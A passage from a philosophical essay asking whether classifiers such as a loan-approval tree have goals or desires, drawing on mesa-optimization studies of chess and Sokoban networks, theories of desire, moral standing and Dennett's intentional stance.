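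Few people would say that the program wants "New York Times" to be an organization, or even that it wants a high score. One reason is that its search ranks descriptions of a sentence that somebody has already written. The robot that goes around a room to avoid breaking a vase instead ranks routes by what would happen if it took them, and then takes the best one. It can also look for another route to the same place if somebody puts a chair in its way, whereas a conditional random field does nothing further if somebody deletes the labels it has produced.

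If a high-scoring sequence counts as an outcome, even a very modest one, and the program therefore has a goal, then a calculator that finds a square root by successive guesses has a goal too. Saying so adds nothing to a description of the calculator's method. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. The conditional random field is a good reason to think that search is not sufficient.

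### Search that networks learn by themselves

Hubinger and colleagues wrote mostly about the possibility that a trained network could carry out a search that nobody programmed. Researchers have since looked for such search inside trained networks, and have found something like it in networks that play games.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that assigns a probability to each legal move. The network is trained much like a classifier. The engine plays games against itself, using an extensive search to choose each move, and the network learns to predict how often the search visited each possible move. The loss is cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. Earlier work had found that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one, although no one programmed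 it to look ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 chess puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the network finally chose another. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. In one example, cutting a single connection that carries information about a later move reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. But the later layers shifted toward safe play, and the solutions often required a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

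They also ran the training search on these puzzles to check what the training objective would have favoured. The search gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the network's second-to-last layer was closer to the search result than its final layer was. If the network had a need to predict the search result, it would be odd to compute a better prediction and then output a worse one. A simpler explanation is that the network learned habits that work in ordinary games, and that these positions probably never came up in training.

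The puzzles are an unusual sample because the researchers chose ones that the final layer got wrong. Across whole games, the full network is much stronger than its second-to-last layer, with a rating of 2268 against 1670. The experiments that altered the network's activity also used only one network. And looking ahead along a winning line does not amount to searching by an explicit objective. The post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests comparing such networks to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on rules of thumb shaped by years of careful search without searching in that second.

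A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban comes closer to the definition. The player has to push boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the network stores a plan as patterns of activity, one set for each direction of movement. It builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the path and removes it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the stored activity in the 59 channels that hold the plan lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%.

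Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They also found a small difference between the training reward and the values the network uses in planning. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but these values do not measure path length. The network usually takes the shorter path because that one tends to connect first, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer of two paths.

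However, this network learned from reward and chooses moves in a game, so we can't infer from it that a loan classifier contains a planner. Taufeeque and colleagues mention a closer comparison, earlier work arguing that transformers (the kind of network behind language models) fit a linear regression to the examples in their input. That would be an internal optimizer whose objective is prediction error, much like the program that tried 101 forecasts for Maria. Taufeeque and colleagues say that this does not amount to agentic behaviour, and the example of the conditional random field suggests the same conclusion.

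### Can a goal imposed from outside be a system's own?

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives a more general reason for denying that algorithms have goals of their own. Living things continually make and repair themselves. A cell produces its own proteins and membranes, and its most basic goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep doing so. Programmers supply an algorithm's instructions, data and objective. Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes and some autonomy, such as selecting among tasks, but he holds that their goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside" and that they always act on behalf of some real agent.

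This fits the loan tree well, since the only clear motives belong to the lender. As a general argument, though, animals are a problem for it. A vervet monkey inherited its liking for sweet fruit from ancestors that ate well, but the liking is still the monkey's. A trainer teaches a sheepdog to bring in the flock, and afterwards the dog really does try to do it. Jaeger himself says that goal-oriented behaviour often results from natural selection, and his example is a bacterium that uses a simple evolved mechanism to swim toward food.

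He could reply that the bacterium's goal is its own because pursuing it keeps the bacterium alive, regardless of where that goal came from, while the loan tree gains nothing from a correct forecast. That is a better argument, but it makes owning a goal depend on self-maintenance. He would also have to explain goals that don't benefit their holder, such as a stranger's wish to preserve a ruined church.

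In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) holds that a language model must be trying to achieve an objective to count as deceitful, but that the objective "may originate in the system or be provided externally". However, Shkolnikov also warns that when a prompt gives a model a character to play, the character's objective does not automatically become the model's.

Where an objective came from is therefore a separate question from whether it operates in the system. The Sokoban network's designers imposed the goal of getting boxes onto targets, and the network's planning now works toward it. The lender made accurate forecasts the goal of the training procedure, but nothing in the finished tree works toward that goal. For that reason the tree has no goal, and it would have none even if it had somehow written its own training objective.

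### Models that keep learning

All of this assumes that training stops before the model is used, but many systems keep learning. Suppose the lender's network updates after every loan, moving its forecast for a group one-tenth of the way toward each new outcome. If a borrower with no missed payments defaults, the forecast for that group rises from 16.7% to 16.7 + 0.1 × 83.3 = 25%. If the borrower repays, it falls to 15%.

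In the updating network, the error is part of the running system. After each outcome, the software calculates how far off the forecast was and uses that error to adjust the weights. These adjustments push the system toward more accurate forecasts, so there is a stronger case that the updating network has a motivation than that the fixed tree does. That case applies to the whole system, including the part that updates the weights. Each forecast still comes from the current weights, before its error can be calculated.

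Even so, the system does very little to become accurate. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender refuses everyone with two or more missed payments and never finds out which of them would have repaid, so the forecast for Maria's group stays at 75%, however wrong it becomes. A different system might approve a few applicants like Maria to collect data on whether they repay and improve its forecasts, even if this caused some losses. It would then be selecting actions by their expected effect on its accuracy, and "it needed to make a better prediction" could be a correct explanation of why Maria got her loan.

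## Would a classifier have desires under the main theories of desire?

A system that approved applicants in order to learn from them would have something close to a desire for accuracy. Whether a simpler system could have one depends on what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about that. A thermostat, for comparison, is about as simple as the loan tree, but it acts on its surroundings by switching on the heating when a room gets too cold.

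| Theory | To desire something is to | Loan tree | Neural classifier | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action, simple version | be disposed to act so as to bring it about | Only if giving an output is an act | Only if giving an output is an act | Yes |
| Action guided by belief | be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about | No | No | No |
| Direction of fit | be in a state that the world should come to match | No | No | The set temperature qualifies |
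| Pleasure | be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so | Not without feelings | Not without feelings | Not without feelings |
| Goodness or reasons | see it as good, or see reasons for it | No | No | No |
| Reward-based learning | use representations of it to drive learning from reward | No | Doubtful in training, no afterwards | No |

### Dispositions to act

Under the simple version of the action theory, very many dispositions count as desires. If returning a forecast is an act, the loan tree desires to return 75% for Maria because it is disposed to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection, that a woman with a tendency to stutter would count as wanting to stutter.

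Michael Smith defends a stricter version, in which a person who desires something is disposed to take whatever actions she believes are likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango will look in the fridge, go to the shop if the fridge is empty, or ask a friend. Her actions depend on her beliefs about what will work.

A thermostat fails this condition. If an electrician connects one to the air conditioner by mistake, it turns on the cooling when the room gets cold and keeps it on as the room gets colder. The loan tree fails in a similar way. Suppose the lender installs new software that approves anyone whose forecast is above 50%. A tree that wanted risky applicants refused would now have to return a low figure for Maria, but this one still returns 75%, and it has no input that could indicate the change.

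*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, which defines belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. We could suppose that the loan tree wants to state each applicant's risk of default and believes that Maria's is 75%, but the definition would fit equally well if we supposed that it wants to state each applicant's chance of repayment and believes that Maria's is 75%. We could find out which belief and desire a person had by asking her to bet on whether Maria will repay. The tree does nothing except return the number, so nothing favours one pair over the other.

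Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more willing to attribute desires to machines. They think many theories of this kind imply that even fairly simple systems have beliefs and desires, and they mention reinforcement learning agents that respond to changes in their environment in ways that promote their goals. Their main example is much richer, a set of simulated characters that each combine a language model with a written record of the character's observations, goals and plans. One character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of its simulated town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in planning. The goal connects many different actions, whereas a desire attributed to the loan tree would explain only one kind of output.

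Even Smith's condition may be too easy to meet. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way. He meets Smith's condition without wanting to double fault. A theory strict enough to exclude him would also exclude the classifier, which already fails the looser condition.

### Could a classifier believe things and want nothing?

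Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have distinguished beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief is like the lender's record of the loans it made in March, and a desire is like its target for the loans it will make in April. If the record is wrong, the lender should correct it, but if April's lending falls short of the target, the lender should make more loans.

The tree's 75% forecast is like the record. If only 20% of borrowers like Maria now default, the forecast is wrong, and nobody would try to fix it by getting more of them to default. A thermostat has both kinds of state, a temperature reading that should match the room and a set temperature that the room should come to match. The loan tree's threshold of two missed payments differs from a set temperature because neither the tree nor the lender tries to bring borrowers to two missed payments.

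Direction of fit is not enough to make something a belief or a desire, since a shopping list has one too. Under Smith's causal test, a belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that it is false, whereas a desire tends to persist and dispose its holder to change the situation. By this test, the fixed tree's forecast is not a belief, because nothing that happens to borrowers can revise it, and it is not a desire, because it does not dispose the tree to change anything. A network that updates after every loan comes closer to having a belief.

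On the Humean view of motivation, belief alone does not move anyone to act. Suppose two lenders both believe that Maria has a 75% risk of default. One refuses her because it wants to avoid losses, and the other offers her a loan at a high rate because it wants the interest. Their shared belief cannot explain why they act differently. Critics such as John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon reply that judging an act to be good or obligatory can move a person without any prior desire. Even if they are right, a forecast of default would not motivate anything by itself, because it is not a judgement that an act is good or obligatory.

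Perhaps, then, a classifier is a pure believer, with beliefs about borrowers and no desires. A Humean can accept this even though the classifier produces an output, because forming a belief does not usually require a desire to form it. A person who hears thunder comes to believe that there is a storm, whether or not she wants to know. If the tree's output is a judgement of this kind, it does not require a desire either. The act is sending the refusal letter, which also depends on the lender's cut-off. The cut-off does have a desire-like direction of fit, because it specifies what should happen to applicants.

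Whether a pure believer is possible depends on the theory of belief. Stalnaker's definition rules it out, because a belief is a disposition to satisfy one's desires, and a system without desires has none to satisfy. On Fred Dretske's theory, an internal state represents a feature of the world if the state is correlated with the feature and learning has put the state to use because of that correlation. The small loan network has a state that is correlated with two or more missed payments, and training gave that state its effect on the output because of the correlation. The state could therefore count as a representation even if the network has no desires.

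The output might also be neither an act nor a judgement. In *Mental Reality*, the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines a machine that sorts discs from square blocks by letting them fall through a round hole and a square hole. Few people would call this a mental ability. Strawson holds that only beings capable of experience have mental properties, though he acknowledges that this is an intuition he isn't arguing for. People who share it will think the loan tree sorts records much as this machine sorts shapes, while those who accept Dretske's theory will put at least the neural classifier closer to judgement. A classifier's output doesn't look much like an act on either view.

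### Pleasure and the weather watchers

On the pleasure theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Strawson is the theory's best-known recent defender. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that if this theory is correct and artificial systems cannot be conscious, then artificial systems cannot have desires.

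A neural classifier would most likely feel displeasure, if at all, during training. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik 2014) notes Winsby's suggestion that training a network through negative experiences might amount to inflicting pain on it. In the loan network, however, training raises the forecast for Maria's group and lowers it for the other group, and both changes reduce the error, so the direction of an update is unrelated to how well the network is doing. A large error might still be unpleasant for some networks, but the mathematics of training gives no reason to think so.

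The pleasure theory also faces an objection unrelated to machines. *Pleasure and Desire* reports that most philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience that one wants to have or to continue. If they are right, explaining desire in terms of pleasure would be circular.

Strawson's main argument against the action theory is a thought experiment, quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), about "weather watchers", intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and care a great deal about the local weather. They have feelings, beliefs and desires, but they lack the physiology for any behaviour and are not even disposed to behave. If such creatures could want the sun to come out, desire does not require a disposition to act.

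Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reply that the weather watchers have no desires. In their view, a person can desire something only if there is at least one thing she could do that she doesn't regard as useless for getting it. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* holds that the creatures might have desires, but that nobody would have reason to attribute any to them, just as physicists have no reason to posit a force that never affects anything. This is a good point about observers, but a weather watcher who felt disappointed every time it rained would have her own evidence that she had a desire.

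A defender of the action theory could also say that the weather watchers would act if they had suitable bodies. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns against this kind of move. If the conditions for triggering a disposition are broad enough, anyone with a desire will have a disposition to act on it, and the claim becomes trivial. The move would also give the loan tree almost any disposition, because with enough extra parts it could do almost anything.

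Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks that Strawson's story succeeds against the action theory but that Strawson offers little argument for his claim that wanting is essentially connected to pleasure. That seems right. If the weather watchers are possible, we cannot show that a classifier lacks desires merely by showing that it cannot act. But the story is convincing only because the creatures have feelings about the weather. The classifier is in nearly the opposite position, since it produces outputs but gives no sign of caring about them. Anyone who rejects the story because they think desire requires action must return to the action theory, and a classifier satisfies only the version of that theory that also applies to stuttering.

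### Seeing something as good

Other theories connect desire to value. Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to appear good. Scanlon holds instead that a motivating desire is a judgement about what one has reason to do. He also describes a kind of desire in which a person's attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of something.

The loan tree does not represent either outcome as good. If the lender renamed the tree's two labels "good" and "bad", the tree would perform the same comparison. A neural network trained on people's ratings of films only predicts which films people will call good, and a person can do that while disliking all of them.

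Scanlon's condition requires attention to considerations that count in favour of the thing desired. A classifier does not meet it, because it deals only in evidence. Maria's missed payments are evidence that she will default, but they do not count in favour of her defaulting. Some neural networks have components that engineers call attention, which control how much one part of the input affects the processing of another, but this selectivity does not satisfy Scanlon's condition. The simulated party planner at least has a goal to which its observations could be relevant, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that such characters use their goals to decide which observations deserve attention.

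These theories may require too much for something to count as a desire. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but they probably have no concept of goodness. If rats can have desires without seeing anything as good, the fact that the tree doesn't see anything as good doesn't show that it lacks desires.

### Learning from reward

The theory closest to machine learning is Timothy Schroeder's, from *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He argues that the brain's dopamine-releasing system lies behind the familiar signs of desire, including action, pleasure and some aspects of attention. This system produces a form of unconscious learning from reward, which Schroeder identifies with desire. In his view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this learning. When a vervet tastes sweet fruit, for example, its brain represents the taste and produces a signal that strengthens the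 behaviour that led to the fruit. Dretske had already proposed that desires determine what counts as a reward in such learning, though he did not offer a complete theory.

On this theory, a creature that could not move or feel might still have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way. It could want sunny days without enjoying them or being moved to do anything about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this can be hard to accept. But under the theory, a machine's lack of a body and feelings would not rule out desire, so whether it had desires would depend on whether its training counts as learning from reward.

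A neural classifier learns from an error signal computed from labelled examples. This signal usually carries more information than a reward. Suppose a network with 1,000 categories labels a photograph of a panda as "bear". The error signal would be computed using the correct label, "panda", whereas a reward of zero would only rule out "bear", leaving 999 possibilities.

With two categories this difference disappears, because learning that "repaid" was wrong reveals that the answer was "default". The lender could train its network with a reward of 1 for each correct label and 0 for each wrong one. For Maria's group, "default" would earn 0.75 on average and "repaid" 0.25, so the network would learn to choose "default". For everybody else it would learn to choose "repaid", and so it would end up giving the same labels as the tree. The feedback carries the same information whether the network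 is trained on rewards or on labels, so it would be strange if the first network had wanted to be right during training and the second had not.

Counting every error signal as a reward signal would make it unclear what the reward is. When a borrower with no missed payments defaults, the updating network raises its forecast for that group from 16.7% to 25%. A program that treats each default as a reward of 1 and each repayment as 0, and estimates how much reward to expect from each group, would also raise its estimate from 16.7% to 25% at the same learning rate. This identical arithmetic does not show that the loan network wants borrowers to default, because a reward strengthens the behaviour that leads to it, and a default does not strengthen any behaviour that leads to more defaults.

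Accuracy is a better candidate for what the network might desire, because training strengthens whatever makes the forecasts accurate. But Schroeder's definition also requires a system to represent what it desires. The loan network has a state that represents missed payments but none that represents its forecast being correct. The training software compares the forecast with the recorded outcome, so if anything desires accuracy, it is the whole set-up of network, records and training software. Even there, the comparison is a subtraction, which we would not normally call a representation of success.

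Schroeder identifies desire with reward-based learning in animals because the brain system responsible for that learning also produces the ordinary effects of desire, such as action and pleasure. A classifier's error signal produces none of these effects, so we have little reason to call its learning a desire, even if it resembles what happens in a brain. Still, someone who accepts Schroeder's definition as it stands could apply it to the training set-up, so it is doubtful, but not clearly false, that a neural classifier has desires during training.

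The case becomes much weaker once training ends, because Schroeder's definition requires a system to use its representations to drive learning, and a fixed network no longer learns. A person's desires are also inactive at times. Someone who wants new skates may not think about them for weeks, but her desire can still affect her when she passes a shop. A fixed network is different because no input can restart its learning.

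A person who lost the ability to learn from reward could still want tea, and could show it by going to the kitchen. This is a good reason to doubt that desire is nothing but learning. It doesn't show that a fixed classifier has desires, though, because the person's desire still affects how she acts after she stops learning.

### Butlin on agents and classifiers

Patrick Butlin asks a closely related question, whether learning can make a system an agent. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) begins with Dretske's theory of action. A bird that learns to eat red pellets has a visual state correlated with red pellets, and it learns to peck when in that state partly because of the correlation. Under this theory, its pecking is therefore an action. A thermostat's outputs are not actions, because a designer, rather than learning, connected its internal states to them.

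Butlin then applies Dretske's theory to AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Training gives AlexNet patterns of activity that correlate with pandas, and connects those patterns to the output "panda" because of that correlation. So AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for action. Butlin takes this as an objection to Dretske, since AlexNet classifies images but pursues no goal.

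What is missing, according to Butlin, is instrumental behaviour, meaning outputs that a system produces because they help it to do well later. Reinforcement learning can produce this. Suppose an artificial monkey can either eat seeds on the ground, for a reward of 1, or climb a tree, for no reward. Once in the tree it can pick fruit for a reward of 10. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation and corrects it using this error:

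reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (current estimate)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, set at 0.9. All the estimates start at zero, and each correction moves an estimate by half of the error. The first time the monkey picks fruit, the error is 10, so the value of picking fruit rises to 5. The next time it climbs, the reward is still zero, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of climbing rises to 2.25. Eating seeds is worth at most 1 if it leads to nothing else, so the monkey learns to climb, even though climbing has never brought a reward directly.

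A classifier cannot learn in this way, because training compares each output with the correct output for that input and does not depend on what happens next. This is true even if its outputs affect later inputs. The updating loan network's forecasts help determine who gets a loan, and therefore which outcomes it learns from, but its learning rule does not factor in this effect, so by Butlin's standard it is not an agent. The version that gets a reward for each correct label is not an agent either, because each borrower's record is independent of the network's earlier labels.

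Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons. The loan tree does not look ahead, which supports the suspicion that Maria's missed payments explain its output without being its motivating reason.

Butlin's account differs from Schroeder's on what happens when training stops. For Butlin, a reinforcement learning system that can no longer learn is still an agent, because its outputs still result from a process that was sensitive to their later effects. He also accepts the odd consequence that a system trained by supervised learning to copy the artificial monkey's choices exactly would not be an agent, even though the original is one and the two would behave identically in every situation.

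This is hard to accept if agency is supposed to explain why a system behaves as it does now, since the two could have the same weights. Butlin's account is more plausible as a theory of which standards apply to a system, in the way that evolutionary history makes it the heart's function to pump. He says himself that it does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. So being an agent in his sense may not be enough for desire. But if desire requires at least this much agency, ordinary classifiers have no desires, either during or after training.

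### Do thin desires bring moral standing?

These theories matter morally because many people think that frustrating a desire is bad for whoever has it. If the simple action theory is correct, a thermostat has a desire about the temperature of the room. If having desires is also enough for moral standing, meaning that a thing matters for its own sake, then the thermostat has some moral standing, and leaving a window open in winter would wrong it very slightly by frustrating its desire.

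Tomasik is willing to accept conclusions of this kind. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006), he says he might give "extremely tiny weight" to satisfying a thermostat's preference for 22.5 degrees. He thinks it would probably be better to thwart the preferences of ten million thermostats than to let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. He points out that animals and people resemble very complicated thermostats, and that we could choose to require a minimum level of complexity before a preference counts at all.

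Tomasik's later argument about reinforcement learning agents depends on sentience, the capacity for experience, and not on preferences alone. He argues that sentience comes in degrees and that these agents carry out simplified versions of animal mental operations that are relevant to wellbeing. He concludes that present agents deserve a very small but nonzero amount of moral consideration. His argument gives little support for extending this consideration to the loan tree, which consists of a single if-then decision. Tomasik describes a program that chooses the action "smile" if its "mood" variable is "happy". He would not call it appreciably conscious, because a single if-then decision is among the most basic things that software does.

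Even on the preference view, it is unclear what would thwart the tree. An open window thwarts a thermostat by keeping the room below the set temperature. If the tree wanted accurate forecasts, refusing Maria would neither satisfy nor frustrate that desire, because nobody would find out whether she would have repaid. If it wanted only to return 75%, it would always get what it wanted.

The thermostat's moral standing does not refute the simple theory of desire, though many people will think it does. The argument for that standing has two premises, and the absurdity of the conclusion does not show which one is false. The objection also won't persuade someone like Tomasik, who does not find the conclusion absurd. The blog post *Complexity is a cop-out* adds that people who explain minds by what they do should not dismiss the thermostat just for being too simple. A better reason to reject the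 simple theory is that it cannot distinguish a desire from a stutter, which is a problem whether or not thermostats have moral standing.

Others accept that simple systems might have desires but deny that desire without consciousness is enough for moral standing. Strawson says the line between beings that have experiences and those that do not is of "supreme moral importance". On this view, an unmet desire matters only if the being that has it can have experiences, and perhaps only if that being can feel good or bad. The fixed loan tree would then have no moral standing even if it had a desire for accuracy.

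This view has several opponents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the simulated party planners could have wellbeing without being conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Ladak's view that an AI system might have moral standing without being conscious if its preferences and goals are complex enough. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists desires and robust agency among the possible grounds for welfare without experience. Robust agency involves abilities such as reflecting on one's goals and assessing one's reasoning.

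Most of these proposals would not extend to a classifier, because they require complex goals or the ability to reflect. The least demanding proposal requires only desire, and a classifier would have desires only under a very permissive theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow that growing is in some sense good for a plant, but deny that the plant therefore has wellbeing. An accurate forecast could be good for the loan tree in the same limited sense.

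## Can a classifier be usefully explained as if it had beliefs and desires?

People who doubt that a classifier has desires may still find it useful to talk as if it did. Someone playing chess against a computer usually thinks about what it is trying to do, without first deciding whether it can want anything. Dennett based a theory of belief and desire on this habit, and Zerilli has applied the theory to neural classifiers.

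### Three ways to predict a machine

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett examines systems whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. He distinguishes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, gives the weather as an example. The strategy works in principle for everything, but it would take far too long for most machines. The design stance ignores the materials and assumes that each part will do its job, so a diagram of the moving parts is enough to predict what a chainsaw will do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to do whatever makes sense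 given those beliefs and desires.

Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. The computer might have 20 or 30 legal moves. Anyone who assumes that it knows the rules and the position, and wants to win, can rank those moves and expect it to choose one of the best four. This is much quicker than working through the program, although it doesn't identify the exact move.

| Stance | Predicting a chess computer | Predicting the loan tree |
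|---|---|---|
| Physical | Calculate the flow of electrons through the machine | Do the same for the lender's server |
| Design | Work through millions of lines of code | Check whether the applicant has missed two or more payments |
| Intentional | Find the best moves for a player who wants to win | Ask what a well-informed forecaster who wanted to be right would say |

The design stance is the easiest and most accurate way to predict what the loan tree will do. The intentional stance takes more thought and gives worse predictions, because someone who treats the tree as a well-informed forecaster might expect it to consider Maria's income, which it ignores.

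### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) defended attributing beliefs even to very simple machines. He considered this legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy's main example of a simple machine is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on.

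McCarthy admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he defends ascribing them partly to provoke people who consider such talk sloppy. But he finds some benefit in it, because the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in different ways. It also helped him think about a fault at home. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact, both thermostats were working and a valve had stuck.

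Most of McCarthy's reasons for attributing beliefs apply better to complicated programs. Someone with a program's complete code may still not know what state it is in, and simulating it could be a billion times too slow. A description of its beliefs and goals may also be easier to understand than the code and closer to what the designer had in mind. McCarthy says attributing mental qualities is most useful for machines we hardly understand, although it is most straightforward for those we do understand.

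We understand how the loan tree works. The rule about missed payments describes both the tree and the small neural network, which computes the same function. We could also say that each model believes either that an applicant is risky or that she is safe, but this description is no shorter than the rule and is less exact.

McCarthy recognised that a system's behaviour might fit more than one set of beliefs. He compared the problem to solving a cryptogram, where a solution that produces a sensible message is almost always the only one unless the cryptogram is very short. The loan tree is like a very short cryptogram because, as with Stalnaker's definition, more than one combination of beliefs and desires fits everything it does.

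### Does the stance apply to everything?

If a thermostat can have beliefs, it is hard to see why a piece of furniture can't. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be there, and we would nearly always be right.

Dennett uses a lectern as an example of where the intentional stance is not useful. Everybody already expects a lectern to stay put, so attributing a desire to it does not improve the prediction. McCarthy excludes stones for a similar reason. He prefers the smallest set of beliefs that accounts for what a system does, and a stone does nothing, so its set is empty.

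The intentional stance is therefore justified only if it predicts better than the alternatives, or about as well with less effort. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes Dennett's view that some computers are undeniably intentional systems because the stance is the most efficient way to predict them, whether or not they really have thoughts or desires. Other researchers have since developed formal measures of goal-directedness based on this kind of comparison.

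The blog post *The Intentional Stance* (2014) objects that Dennett holds two conflicting views. He says that an intentional system is just something people can successfully treat as one, but also that there are objective limits on when they are justified in doing so. These claims seem compatible, because whether a strategy succeeds can be a matter of fact. For example, there is a fact about whether a shortcut saves a walker time, although it may depend on where she starts.

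The usefulness of the stance similarly depends on what the person making the prediction already knows. It is no use to someone who has read the loan tree's rule, but it might help someone who hasn't.

Under Bennett's test, beliefs and desires should unify behaviours that otherwise have little in common. An animal that looks for food in many different ways is therefore a good candidate for the stance, but a thermostat is not, because a single switch accounts for everything it does.

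### Zerilli's argument for treating networks as believers

Zerilli is interested in explanations that help people judge whether an automated decision was justified. He argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires often suffices, provided it also lets people predict what the system will do. The explanation doesn't have to describe what happens inside the system.

Zerilli's first argument is based on parity with human beings. An institution that gives a machine a job a person used to do should generally hold it to the same standards. A judge can explain a lenient sentence by saying that she believed the offender was remorseful and that she wanted to rehabilitate him, and nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli adds that deep networks, like brains, are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, so it makes little sense to demand a much deeper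 explanation from one than from the other. He accepts that special features of a machine could outweigh the presumption of equal standards.

He also argues that such explanations have two advantages that do not depend on the comparison with people, brevity and predictive accuracy. A council that bans tall buildings could publish scans of its members' brains at the moment they voted, but residents would learn more from hearing that the council believed the ban would protect local parks. People can also check an explanation by using it to predict other decisions, which should work if it has correctly identified what mattered. Accuracy is not enough without brevity, because an exact copy of a network would predict its outputs perfectly without helping anyone understand them.

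Zerilli applies this to a neural network that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend if released on parole. It takes 80 inputs, which might include a prisoner's age and number of previous arrests, and has hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 neurons. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the network has 1,360 weights, not counting those leading to the output, and a list of them would be of no use to a prisoner.

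Zerilli suggests that we treat the inputs as the network's beliefs about the prisoner, and the generalisations it has learned as its beliefs about reoffending. These generalisations might include that anyone over 21 whose offence scores above 8 for seriousness is high-risk, and that well-behaved prisoners are low-risk. Someone who knew these could predict that the network would rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low-risk.

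The rules are invented, but Zerilli points to evidence that a few beliefs can predict much of what a real tool does. Dressel and Farid showed in 2018 that a person's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the scores of a risk-assessment tool that used 137 variables, though Zerilli notes that this tool may not have been a neural network. He also thinks that knowing a few of a tool's beliefs is usually enough to challenge its decision. If a tool associated Hispanic heritage with crime, for example, a prisoner could contest its score without knowing anything else about it.

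Zerilli's clearest example is a network trained to tell wolves from huskies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin studied it with LIME, which alters parts of a single input and records how the output changes, and found that the network was relying on snow. The wolf photographs in its training data generally had snow in the background, while the husky photographs did not. Zerilli describes the network as believing that snow indicates a wolf and concluding from the snow in a photograph that the animal must be one. That description is enough to reject the network's reasoning, because snow is not a feature of wolves.

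The example shows how useful a short explanation can be, but the word "believe" adds little to it. "The network outputs 'wolf' when there is snow in the picture" is just as brief and predicts the same labels. Zerilli accepts that an explanation without mental vocabulary may be enough if it is equally brief and accurate. His argument is therefore a good defence of explaining complicated models simply, but a weaker defence of attributing beliefs to them.

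Attributing beliefs to a classifier can even make our predictions about it worse. If a person believed that snow indicates a wolf, we would expect her to reconsider on learning that the photographer had taken all the wolf pictures in winter, which the trained network cannot do. We would also expect her to hesitate over a snowy picture of an animal wearing a collar, but the network might never have learned to notice collars. By Zerilli's own standard of predictive accuracy, these misleading expectations count against calling the network's rule a belief.

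### What does a trivial desire explain?

Zerilli has more difficulty attributing desires to classifiers. A thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and acts to restore that temperature when it changes. A parole network only reproduces the kind of responses it learned in training. We could say that it wants to reproduce them, but he grants that this just means its goal is to do what it does. He concedes that the desires of such networks are "somewhat trivial" compared with their beliefs.

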